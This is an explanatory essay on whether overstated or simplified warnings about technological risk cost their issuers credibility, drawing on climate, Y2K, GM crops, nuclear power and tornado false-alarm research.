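# The credibility costs of simplified warnings in earlier campaigns on technological risk

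## What is a credibility cost, and how could one be detected?

A credibility cost is a loss of trust or influence that people who warn of a danger suffer because they overstated the warning or left out something important. Such a cost is hard to detect because trust in scientists, officials and campaign groups rises and falls for many reasons, so a loss that follows a bad warning may have another cause. People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence now must decide how far to simplify, and much of the evidence comes from five older campaigns about technological risk.

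Campaigners against nuclear power warned from the 1970s that reactor accidents and radiation would kill very large numbers of people. Serious accidents followed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, but the campaigners' highest estimates of deaths were far above those of United Nations scientists.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production of the gases.

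According to the American Institute of Physics in *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980*, most climate scientists thought global warming likely by the end of the 1970s, and a few of them made the public fully aware of it in the hot summer of 1988. The planet has warmed since, and greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades.

When genetically modified crops reached European shops in the mid-1990s, campaigners warned of harm to health and of altered genes spreading into wild plants. Scientific academies have since found no sign that the approved foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, yet the European Union has kept the crops almost entirely out of its fields.

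In the late 1990s, computer specialists warned that programs storing the year as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 and fail, a problem known as the Y2K bug. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only minor faults occurred on 1 January 2000.

### Ways of simplifying a warning

A simplified warning is a public warning that leaves out uncertainty, conditions, comparisons or benefits that the people issuing it knew about or should have known about. An overstatement is a claim that the danger is larger, more certain or closer than the evidence at the time supported. This definition relies on the evidence at the time because a careful forecast can fail and a reckless one can come true by luck.

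Uncertainty is the easiest thing to drop from a warning. In the summer of 1988, American television reports attributed drought and heat to the greenhouse effect, usually with a ten-second graphic of coloured arrows. The climatologist Stephen Schneider had argued for years that the warming was plausible, and he welcomed the attention. But Schneider (1988) pointed out in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* that a displaced jet stream had steered the storms of May and June into Canada, and that nobody could infer a global trend from one year's weather.

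Another way is to present the worst case as the expected one. An honest account of a risk can include a bad outcome that is possible but not expected, if it also gives the probability. Shortly before his death in 2010, Schneider told an Australian television audience that he would not take a 10% risk with the planet's life-support system. He added that anyone who then reported him as certain of the worst case had misframed him. The climatologist Judith Curry (2011) reprinted the exchange in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*. The scenario must also be possible. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) ruled out an imminent release of Arctic methane big enough to seriously affect the global climate, partly because the Arctic has been warmer before without one.

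A credibility cost is easier to measure when a warning includes a date, because the date fixes when the public could have noticed that the warning had failed. The Economist's *Forecasters of scarcity and doom are not only invariably wrong* (1997) collects many failed forecasts, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich's claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A newspaper column, *Doomsayers Scare Tactics* (1998), repeats the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's rule that dates work best when they are five to ten years ahead, near enough to cause anxiety and far enough off for most people to forget.

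Leaving out benefits and comparisons is harder to spot, since every sentence in the warning may be true. The Economist complained that people alarmed by synthetic carcinogens seldom heard that coffee and organic broccoli contain natural substances just as carcinogenic at high doses. A later column, *The Sorcerers' Apprehension* (2000), similarly argued that hospitals and schools could have made better use of some of the $12 billion Australia spent on Y2K repairs.

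A warning can be short without being simplified in this sense. Schneider asked his audiences to imagine summer weather as a roll of dice on which greenhouse gases were replacing some of the cold faces with warm ones. The image takes seconds to explain and keeps the main uncertainty, because no single hot summer can show that the dice are loaded.

### Whose trust is at stake

Officials may stop listening to a campaign while the general public still does, or the reverse. Allies can lose patience too, particularly scientists who share a cause and have to answer for its slogans. Trust is also distinct from policy influence, which is a campaign's effect on laws, regulations, treaties and public spending, because a law can stay in force after the people who campaigned for it have lost their reputation.

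Spillover is a loss of credibility that falls on other warnings, or on experts who did not overstate anything. A commenter on a climate blog had believed Ehrlich in the 1970s, left school and considered emigrating to Australia or New Zealand. The forecasts mostly did not come true, and the commenter had since taken a "rather jaundiced view" of scientific claims about the environment in general. *The Sorcerers' Apprehension* follows the same reasoning, moving from the quiet New Year of 2000 to doubts about greenhouse gases and genetically modified food. Campaigners' exaggerations can also reduce trust in scientists. In the 2010 broadcast, an audience member said he distrusted climate scientists because he had never heard one rebuke a politician or an environmentalist for exaggerating. Schneider replied that he had been doing so for forty years.

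Understatement carries the same risk. Schmidt described a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists play down bad outcomes to keep people hopeful and lose credibility if the public finds out. He doubted that many scientists do this.

### Why an averted danger looks like a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist or was much smaller than stated. An averted danger is a real one that did not materialise because people acted on the warning. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the danger was real and whether anyone acted.

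| | People acted on the warning | People did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Averted danger. Little harm follows. | Disaster. The harm arrives. |
| **The danger was absent or much smaller than stated** | False alarm, plus the cost of the precautions. Little harm follows. | False alarm at little cost. Little harm follows. |

In three of the four boxes, little or nothing happens. People see the outcome and have to guess which box it belongs to, and when nothing happens, the easiest guess is that there was nothing to fear. The preparedness paradox is the tendency of an averted danger to look like a false alarm afterwards, and Y2K is the usual example.

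Whether a warning was exaggerated depends on what would have happened without the precautions, and the answer differs even between cases that look alike. The Economist listed acid rain among the failed scares. The United Nations reported in 1986 that 23% of Europe's trees were moderately or severely damaged, yet the stock of wood in European forests grew during that decade. This growth is fair evidence that the alarm about dying forests, at least, was exaggerated. City air is a different case. In *On Prophecies of Environmental Doom*, the economists Portney and Oates agreed with the magazine that prophets of doom have a very bad record, but objected that it had ignored the laws those prophets helped to bring about. Air pollution had fallen in virtually every American metropolitan area over twenty-five years, mainly because of the federal controls of 1970, which dire warnings had done much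 to prompt.

Air pollution is another case that the table oversimplifies. Ehrlich predicted in 1969 that smog disasters would be killing 200,000 Americans a year by the mid-1970s. Smog was a real danger, and people acted on it, so the failed forecast does not make it a false alarm. But the forecast was an overstatement when he made it, and later success in cleaning the air does not excuse it.

Officials who avert a danger may get little thanks for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American spending on natural disasters with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. But Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political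 Party* (2026) describes newer research by Short and colleagues, who found majority support for prevention, even with its trade-offs, across parties and at every level of trust in government. Both findings could be true, since people may favour prevention when asked but not notice averted disasters when they vote.

### Tests for a credibility cost

To detect a credibility cost, a researcher needs to know when an overstatement was exposed and to have measurements of trust from before and after that date. Most campaigns have neither. Trust may also not fall. In the 1990s, critics of the environmental movement complained that failed forecasts had not damaged the forecasters' credibility. Lester Brown of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group in Washington, had been predicting food shortages since 1973, and The Economist found him as popular with newspapers as ever. The magazine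 asked its readers, "Will you believe the next one?", urging them to withdraw trust that, by its own account, the forecasters had not yet lost.

If trust did fall, the next question is whether it fell further than in a comparable group. If trust in climate scientists drops by eight points in the year after a scandal while trust in doctors drops by six, the scandal could explain about two points of the drop. But if the scandal also reduces trust in doctors, this spillover makes the gap too small. A good comparison group therefore has to share the general change in public mood without being blamed for the scandal, and few groups meet both conditions.

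Researchers can also compare people, or places, that have seen different numbers of failed warnings. Those who study weather warnings do this to look for the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Portney and Oates feared that environmental alarms could similarly end in "public weariness and indifference". They also saw that campaigners raise these alarms anyway because the American political system seems to need a crisis before it acts.

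Detecting a credibility cost also requires asking whether opponents would have attacked anyway. Accounts of the climate debate conflict on this. AIP describes corporations and conservatives who spent large sums to sow doubt once the subject became tied to the cost of regulation, and they would presumably have done so however careful the scientists had been. Curry argues that sceptics organised largely in response to the tactics of Schneider and other outspoken scientists in the 1980s and early 1990s. The order of events would help to decide between these accounts, as would checking whether opponents attacked careful warnings as hard as careless ones. Careless warnings can make even an inevitable attack more damaging, so the test also has to cover how well the attack worked.

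### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Schneider himself gave critics their best-known material of this kind. In his 1988 editorial he worried that climate scientists would lose public interest and "some of our credibility as well" if the summer of 1989 was cold and wet. He called their position a double ethical bind, because loyalty to the scientific method required caveats, but a twenty-second television spot that might reach 50 million people had no room for them.

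Schneider put it more vividly in October 1989 to Jonathan Schell, who was writing for the American magazine *Discover*. Scientists, he said, have promised the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they also want a better world, which in this case meant reducing the risk of disastrous climatic change. For that they need public support, which requires media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he continued, along with "simplified, dramatic statements" and little mention of doubts. He said no formula could resolve this conflict and each scientist had to find the balance "between being effective and being honest", which he hoped meant "being both".

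Critics who quote Schneider usually omit his last sentence. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) compares the original with the version in a *Detroit News* editorial. The newspaper had removed the last sentence, the promise to include every caveat, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the mention of climate risk. That mention gave the aim, so without it the words "to do that" no longer refer to anything. In *Resources and Population*, published in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, the economist Julian Simon (1996) went further. His version opened with the advice that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said, and he offered it as proof that some forecasters knowingly exaggerate. Simon told the editor of the error after the issue was in print, and the newsletter gave Schneider space to reply.

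In that reply, Schneider (1996) insisted that he had been deploring soundbite journalism. He listed the remedies his critics had left out: metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and a range of writings, from editorials to books, where curious readers can find the caveats. The 1988 editorial mostly supports his account, but in it he also wrote of trade-offs between honesty and effect. He asked colleagues for phrases that would not do "too much damage" to the complexity of the science, thereby conceding that some damage was acceptable.

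The shortened quotation kept circulating after it was corrected. The Australian columnist of 1998 praised Schneider for being "frank enough to admit" his tactics. Two years later, the column on Y2K repeated the shortened words without his name, as the confession of "one prominent Cassandra". In *Google and the quote doctors*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) traced the doctored text through Simon, the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg (who printed the full passage in a footnote), *The Economist*, the *Guardian* and the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Quiggin noted that Schneider's accusers had themselves dropped the qualifications to make a dramatic statement.

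It is unclear whether this was a credibility cost, because nobody measured trust before and after. Schneider made no claim about the climate in the passage, so he overstated nothing, but he gave opponents a reason to discount whatever climate scientists said next. The *Detroit News* cut the text and Simon added to it, which suggests that the original served them less well and that without it they would have looked for something else.

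Several commenters on the ClimateSight post, including one who supported major changes for the sake of the environment, had read the whole passage and thought its closing sentence did little to redeem it. Blog commenters are self-selected, so their views don't show what the wider public thought, but a few of these were the sort of ally a campaign most needs to keep. Steve LaBonne, a forensic scientist who was not a climate sceptic, wrote under Quiggin's post that the remark had damaged Schneider's colleagues and probably set back his cause. As an expert witness, LaBonne made it a rule to point out the limits of his results himself, before cross-examination.

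## Do people stop heeding warnings after false alarms?

People sometimes respond less to warnings after false alarms, but the effect is small in experiments and appears in only some studies of real emergencies. The best measurements come from weather warnings, especially tornado warnings in the United States. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. About three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, a share forecasters call the false-alarm ratio.

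False alarms are also easier to identify for weather than for most other risks. People can't prevent a tornado, so a false alarm can't be confused with a danger that the warning helped avert, and researchers can count false alarms from official records.

### Experiments with money and points

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran some of the early experiments on false alarms and described them in a 1984 book. He threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the threat. Each false alarm made the warning system less credible to them, according to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, an article in the science magazine Nautilus.

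In a more everyday task from LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), 354 psychology students played a road company deciding each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in virtual money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students had advice from a computer program. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the program recommended salting 45 times at the normal level of false alarms and was wrong 29 times (64%). At the higher level, it recommended salting 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68%). Students who received the extra false alarms followed the advice less often, trusted it less and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate.

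A slightly lower false alarm rate made no significant difference, and a very low one led to worse decisions, since a program that rarely recommends salting will miss some frosts. Telling students the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. This may be because someone told only to salt tonight will see a mild night as the program's mistake, while someone told there is a 30% chance of frost has less reason to.

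Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, came closer to testing overstatement. They recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to play ten "seasons" online. In each season, players held 500 points, worth £5, and lost them all if the season was extreme and they had not bought protection. They first saw a forecast of the chance of an extreme season, with a warning attached if the chance was 60% or more, and then stated the most they would pay for protection.

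The computer gave some players accurate forecasts, some too many warnings and some too few, without telling them which. For players given too many warnings, the forecasts overstated the risk by 45 percentage points in about half the seasons, so a season with a true risk of 15% came with a forecast of 60% and a warning. These players saw false alarms in 48% of their first nine seasons, compared with 13% for players given accurate forecasts.

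In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast. After a warning, players who had always had accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and players with a history of false alarms offered 305. The difference of about 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation, is small for such heavy exaggeration. But false alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as recent ones did, so the effect persisted. Players in both groups still offered more when the forecast probability was higher, and the probability affected their offers more than their history did.

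Missed alarms had the opposite effect. Players whose forecasts had warned too rarely learned to expect worse than the forecast. They offered 349 points after a warning and 202 without one, while players with accurate forecasts offered 170 without a warning.

### What people do when a tornado is coming

The most alarming evidence comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they estimated that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They had no data on whether people took shelter, so they could only infer from the casualties that false alarms had made people careless.

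For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010, asking people what they had done during severe weather in the previous few weeks. The interviews covered 17 episodes, most of which had produced tornadoes. The researchers then compared the answers with each county's official false-alarm ratio. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 5% with each additional percentage point.

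Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms change behaviour, but they urged caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part. They also had just one false-alarm ratio for each of the 17 places, so a few unusual places could have produced the result.

The respondents had little idea how many warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale on which 1 meant "never", although more than half of warnings were officially false alarms in most areas. People's beliefs about how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted. Trust in local forecasters was slightly lower where false alarms were more common, but people with more trust were not significantly more likely to act either. Even with something as simple as a tornado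 warning, a loss of trust may therefore not show up in how people respond.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a different result with four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where most of the country's tornado deaths occur. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure in their counties averaged 87% to 88%. About 30% lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. Respondents' estimates did not correlate with the true figures.

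Neither the true false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting, which Lim and colleagues found puzzling. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take more care. When asked how they react to a false alarm, 58% agreed that it makes them more likely to listen next time and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. The feelings that increased most after a false alarm were relief and gratitude.

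Lim and colleagues advised forecasters to issue a warning when in doubt. But Simmons and Sutter had estimated that accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes would not reduce casualties, because the harm from the extra false alarms would cancel the gain from better detection.

### Why the findings conflict

Some of the conflict comes from comparing places. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that the frequency of false alarms varies with where people live, which is correlated with income, background risk and many other factors that affect how they prepare. A county with many weak, short-lived storms could have both a high false-alarm ratio and residents with good reason to be relaxed. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but only random assignment, as in the online experiment, accounts for the ones they have not.

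The ratios are also imprecise. The average county in the southeastern surveys had fewer than 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one more confirmed tornado would change its ratio by about eight percentage points. Errors of that size can hide a small effect, so the null result of Lim and colleagues is weaker evidence than their large sample suggests. They also relied on people's memories of past storms and predictions of their own behaviour, and people who say they will heed the next warning may not.

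Experiments have the opposite bias in one respect, because players see the outcome of every forecast. Trainor and colleagues note that outside the laboratory there is no mechanism for telling the public that a warning was false or why. People who sheltered and heard nothing more may never have counted the warning as a false alarm.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen. Another 35% described a warning with no good basis, and a few of these spoke of forecasters lying. The same unfulfilled warning could therefore lower one person's trust in a forecaster and leave another's unchanged. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, Mackie (2023) concluded that a single false alarm usually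 does not reduce later response if people understand why it happened, but that people act less over time on warnings about hazards with many false alarms.

A survey may also find no change on average if false alarms make some people stop listening and others more careful. In July 2020 a siren in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, wrongly announced that the dam upstream had failed, and residents fled in a traffic jam. Seven more false alarms followed in four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real, but the director of the senior centre said the episode had left her organisation better prepared. After Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018, at least one survey respondent said he could never trust the state's emergency agency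 again, while others said they would be readier next time.

The experiments are the best evidence on cause and effect, and they suggest that the cry-wolf effect is real but modest. The tornado studies do not settle whether the effect is large enough to matter when lives are at stake.

### How many false alarms are worth it

A long run of false alarms does not prove that the warnings were bad. Suppose that, for a village, losing the flock to a wolf is 100 times as bad as responding to a warning. Responding is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. At exactly 1%, the villagers turn out a hundred times for each flock they save, and they break even. The AI safety researcher Katja Grace makes this argument on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, and concludes that a hundredfold difference justifies up to 99 false alarms for each wolf.

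As a general rule, a warning is worth heeding when the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If turning out costs villagers 1% of the flock's value and saves the whole flock, the threshold is a 1% chance of a wolf. If it saves only half the flock, the threshold doubles to 2%. A shepherd who warns whenever the chance is above 1% will sometimes warn when it is much higher, so fewer than 99 in 100 of the warnings will be false.

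For the road company in LeClerc and Joslyn's study, salting cost $1,000 and a frost on untreated roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20%. The advice could therefore be good even with a false-alarm ratio of 64%. The students with more false alarms received eleven more recommendations to salt, two of which were right. Following all eleven would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000, so the extra advice was only slightly worse than none. These students still trusted the program less.

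Neighbours may have less reason than the shepherd to act on a warning. A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that if the ratio of effort to possible loss is 1 to 100 for the shepherd, it may be only 1 to 10 for the neighbours. Suppose a wolf comes after one warning in 21. Responding to all 21 would take the shepherd 21 units of effort and save 100, but it would take a neighbour 21 and save only 10. This neighbour would want at least a 10% chance of a wolf before responding, and most of the shepherd's warnings would fall short of that.

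Neighbours who stay in bed on these terms may still believe the shepherd completely and simply have less to lose. A researcher who measured only how many turned out would record a cry-wolf effect even though the shepherd had lost no credibility. The shepherd would lose credibility if he had shouted "wolf" without giving the odds and the neighbours later worked out that the chance had been 5%. Stating the probability lets each listener decide how much risk justifies getting up, instead of leaving that decision to the shepherd.

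Tornado warnings can take up a lot of the public's time. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. The Weather Service then warned whole counties. In October 2007 it began to warn only the area in a storm's path, which was expected to save more than 160 million of those hours a year. A narrower warning reaches fewer people who are in no danger, so it takes less of the public's time without requiring forecasters to ignore any storms.

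False alarms can also make listeners less likely to respond next time, so the best threshold for warning depends on how readily they stop responding. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this to the standard calculation by letting compliance vary with the false-alarm rate. In an invented example, a village has ten nights a year with a 20% chance of a wolf and a hundred nights with a 2% chance. As before, responding costs 1 and an unprotected attack costs 100. If the shepherd warns on all 110 nights and everyone responds, the village pays 110 and saves an expected 400, a gain of 290. If he warns only on the ten riskiest nights, it pays 10 and saves an expected 200, a gain of 190.

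Frequent warnings are therefore better than rare ones unless the response falls below about two-thirds. The 8% drop in the online experiment is far too small to reach that point, although players' choices about points only roughly approximate villagers' choices about getting out of bed. If villagers behaved like those players, the shepherd should keep warning on the 2% nights.

### Keeping score

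Grace mainly objects to how people judge the warner afterwards. Most warnings concern unlikely events, so even an accurate warner will usually see nothing happen. She thinks people still treat a single unfulfilled warning as shameful, and that this frightens those who see real dangers, including dangers from AI, into keeping quiet. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* illustrates the same mistake with a story in which the villagers find no wolf and decide that the boy's probability was wrong.

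Grace also points out that if a warning never loses credibility when the predicted harm doesn't happen, an alarmist can keep raising alarms forever. She proposes collecting the predictions of a person or movement and scoring the whole record.

People can learn a good deal from a record of past warnings, but slowly. If someone correctly gives twenty unrelated dangers a 5% chance each, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens, so twenty quiet outcomes are weak evidence against that person. Had the same person given each danger a 50% chance, the odds against twenty quiet outcomes would be about a million to one. Distinguishing a 5% chance from a 1% chance takes longer. After sixty quiet outcomes the 5% claim looks doubtful, since such a run would happen less than one time in twenty if the claim were right, and more than half the time if the true chance were 1%.

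One commenter on Grace's post argued that people who report their real beliefs need not worry about false alarms, because listeners will learn how much to discount their warnings. Another thought this would encourage vague warnings, since a warning with no date is hard to prove wrong. Someone replied that listeners regard vague forecasters as useless from the start.

### From tornadoes to campaigns

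A campaign about one technological danger provides much less evidence of whether its warnings are accurate than a series of tornado warnings does. A county may receive a dozen tornado warnings in five years and could check each of them within a day. Campaigners may repeat a warning hundreds of times over thirty years, but if the danger is the same each time, the years without a disaster are not independent tests of the warning. The outcome may come after the people who gave the warning have retired, and precautions may have changed it.

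Campaigns also ask people to give up more than weather warnings do. Heeding a tornado warning means sheltering for an hour or so, while a campaign may ask a country to close an industry. People who work in that industry will reasonably demand a higher probability of harm before they support closing it than people who would only gain from its closure. Falling support could therefore reflect the size of the sacrifice as much as lost trust.

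The small effects in the weather studies may understate how much a failed warning damages a campaign's credibility. Tornado survivors underestimated false alarms partly because nobody was counting for them, but campaigners have opponents who will count and publicise their failures. Politics can affect even weather warnings. In 2026 officials in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered evacuations before a dangerous swell that did limited damage, and critics asked whether they had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, also describe a mayor who refused to declare an emergency before a cyclone and suggested that such declarations were becoming "woke". They argue that the problem in such cases is distrust of institutions more than tiredness with warnings. Their article is a commentary without measurements, but it describes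 a distrust that most of the tornado studies did not have to consider.

Of the five older campaigns, the Y2K campaign was most like a weather warning, because it had a fixed date and the whole world could see the outcome within a day. But programmers' years of repairs changed the event itself, which sheltering from a tornado can't do.

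## Why is Y2K remembered as a hoax?

Many people remember Y2K as a hoax because the loudest warnings predicted a collapse, no collapse came, and hardly anyone saw the repairs. The fault was real, but some warnings were exaggerated and some of the money went on machines that were never in danger. When YouGov polled Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024, 68% called Y2K an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources, and 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed well.

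### The fault and its repair

Computer memory was scarce and expensive in the 1960s, so programmers left the century out of dates. They stored 22 October 1965 as 102265, and their programs assumed that every year began with 19. The example comes from a 2019 essay, reprinted in Newsday, by Zachary Loeb, a historian who wrote his dissertation on Y2K.

Suppose a bank lent $1,000 in 1995 at 5% simple interest. By 2000, the loan has earned five years' interest, or $250. A program that stores years as two digits calculates the loan's age as 00 − 95 = −95 years and the interest as −$4,750, which would mean the bank owes the borrower money. Programs that processed future dates failed before 2000. Loeb mentions card systems that refused credit cards with the expiry year 00 because they treated the cards as having expired in 1900.

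An article in The Conversation describes two ways to repair the loan program. Programmers could store all four digits of the year, or, more cheaply, add a rule that years from 00 to 50 belong to the 2000s and years from 51 to 99 to the 1900s. With the rule, the program reads 00 as 2000 and 95 as 1995, and gets five years again. The rule will fail in the middle of this century if the program is still in use.

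Neither repair was difficult, but finding every date was. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which governments set up under the United Nations to share information about the fault, reported that most organisations had never made a full list of their computer systems. Embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment, were also a worry because owners usually had to replace them. At first nobody knew which ones depended on the date.

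### Who gave the warnings

Engineers were the first to warn that systems would fail unless somebody fixed them. The computer scientist Robert Bemer tried to raise the alarm in 1971. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, one engineer recalls that when he told his boss about the fault 22 years ahead, the boss replied that somebody would fix it by then. "Doomsday 2000", a 1993 article by Peter de Jager in the trade magazine *Computerworld*, finally drew wide attention.

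American officials took up the warning from 1996 and kept the condition that it applied if nothing was done. John Koskinen, who ran President Clinton's council on Y2K, boarded a nearly empty flight to New York on 31 December 1999 to show that the country was ready. He later told Francine Uenuma, for *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (2019), that he would not have taken the flight if nobody had done anything.

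As repairs advanced, the official message became calmer. In KSJD's *Y2K*, a radio interview for the 25th anniversary, Loeb said that by the start of 1999 officials and computer staff were predicting nothing worse than a "bump in the road". According to a National Science Foundation grant summary reproduced in the Grantome database, technical experts also generally expected minor problems or none, but could not be certain.

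Officials also made large errors. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the share at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Repeating the forecast in 1998 was not an overstatement, because those test results did not yet exist, but repeating it in December 1999 would have been.

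Consultants had a motive to exaggerate the Y2K problem because they had services to sell. The economist John Quiggin (2004), in a draft of his paper *The Y2K scare*, points out that the Gartner Group both promoted concern about Y2K and advised companies on how to deal with it. This doesn't prove that consultants exaggerated. Gartner also estimated that only about 10% of failures would fall on 1 January 2000, which made a sudden worldwide crash seem less likely.

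Taskforce 2000, a British business body, had less excuse for its warning. On 8 November 1999 it advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. By then the American government had asked multinational companies about the utilities they relied on abroad, and had reason to expect very few significant disruptions anywhere. The management scholar Stuart Umpleby (2001) describes those inquiries in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*.

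People who predicted collapse dropped the condition altogether. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, expected Y2K to sweep modern society away and make room for a simpler one. The programmer Ed Yourdon, a more respectable figure, popularised an argument about connected systems in *Time Bomb 2000*, which MIT Libraries (2011) describe as a collection of worst-case scenarios. If twenty independent systems each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that at least one system will probably fail. To predict collapse, one must also assume that the 10% figure is accurate and that one failure would bring down the other systems.

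In the published version of *The Y2K scare* (2005), Quiggin credits Koskinen with popularising the prophets' favourite phrase, "the end of the world as we know it". Koskinen had used it to describe what would happen if all work stopped. Few policymakers took North seriously, but Quiggin argues that he was useful to them. With North at one extreme, advocates of checking everything could present themselves as the sensible centre and dismiss sceptics as the other extreme.

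### What the repairs cost and what still broke

Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The Senate committee cited a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, including about $8.5 billion in federal spending. The Cooperation Center put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. Later writers most often repeated a *Newsweek* journalist's estimate of $500 billion for total worldwide spending.

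Hundreds of faults still appeared in January 2000. A bank's error delayed $50 million in US Medicare payments by a day. A military intelligence satellite system failed at its ground station. An Italian court system erased its records for 1999, hospitals in Egypt reported failed dialysis machines, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. A boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heating. The Senate committee gathered these cases from sources it thought reliable, but it could not verify each one or prove that the date change had caused it.

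The repairs caused some of the trouble. Software that the telephone company Ameritech had installed to avoid Y2K faults filled Milwaukee's directory of government numbers with errors, and the company had to reprint the section. A Florida county sent its water bills a month late for a similar reason.

Y2K managers who met in California in late January heard that 80% of failures had been insignificant, 16% had briefly interrupted a service and 4% had interrupted one significantly, according to Umpleby. Staff had often switched equipment to manual operation or stood by to repair it. The Cooperation Center concluded that no critical service had suffered a serious disruption at regional, national or global level.

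### Were the repairs necessary?

Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, but argues that most of the money spent on them was wasted. His main evidence is that countries and firms that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the rollover its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries had done nothing, and they had few problems when they reopened.

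He thinks most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing in advance only the few systems that must never stop, such as an aircraft's navigation, and mending the rest if they broke. He adds that the evidence for this policy was available by mid-1999, when many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year and no critical system had failed. Gartner's figures implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, which would still have meant no critical failures.

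That calculation assumes the systems that handled 2000 dates early were typical of the rest. They may not have been, since companies had reason to start repairs with the systems that would fail soonest. But Quiggin correctly predicted the outcome in print in September 1999.

Defenders of the repairs reply first that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. That explains the calm in very poor countries, but Quiggin calls that explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. The defenders' own figures also give it only limited support. The Cooperation Center's spending index for 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. If the number of computers explained the differences in spending, the adjustment should have removed most of the gap.

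The same index is hard to reconcile with Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries had a large official response, which he blames on their readiness to sue. Sweden is not an English-speaking country. Neither are Denmark and the Netherlands, which some analysts told the Senate committee had spent about as much per head as the United States.

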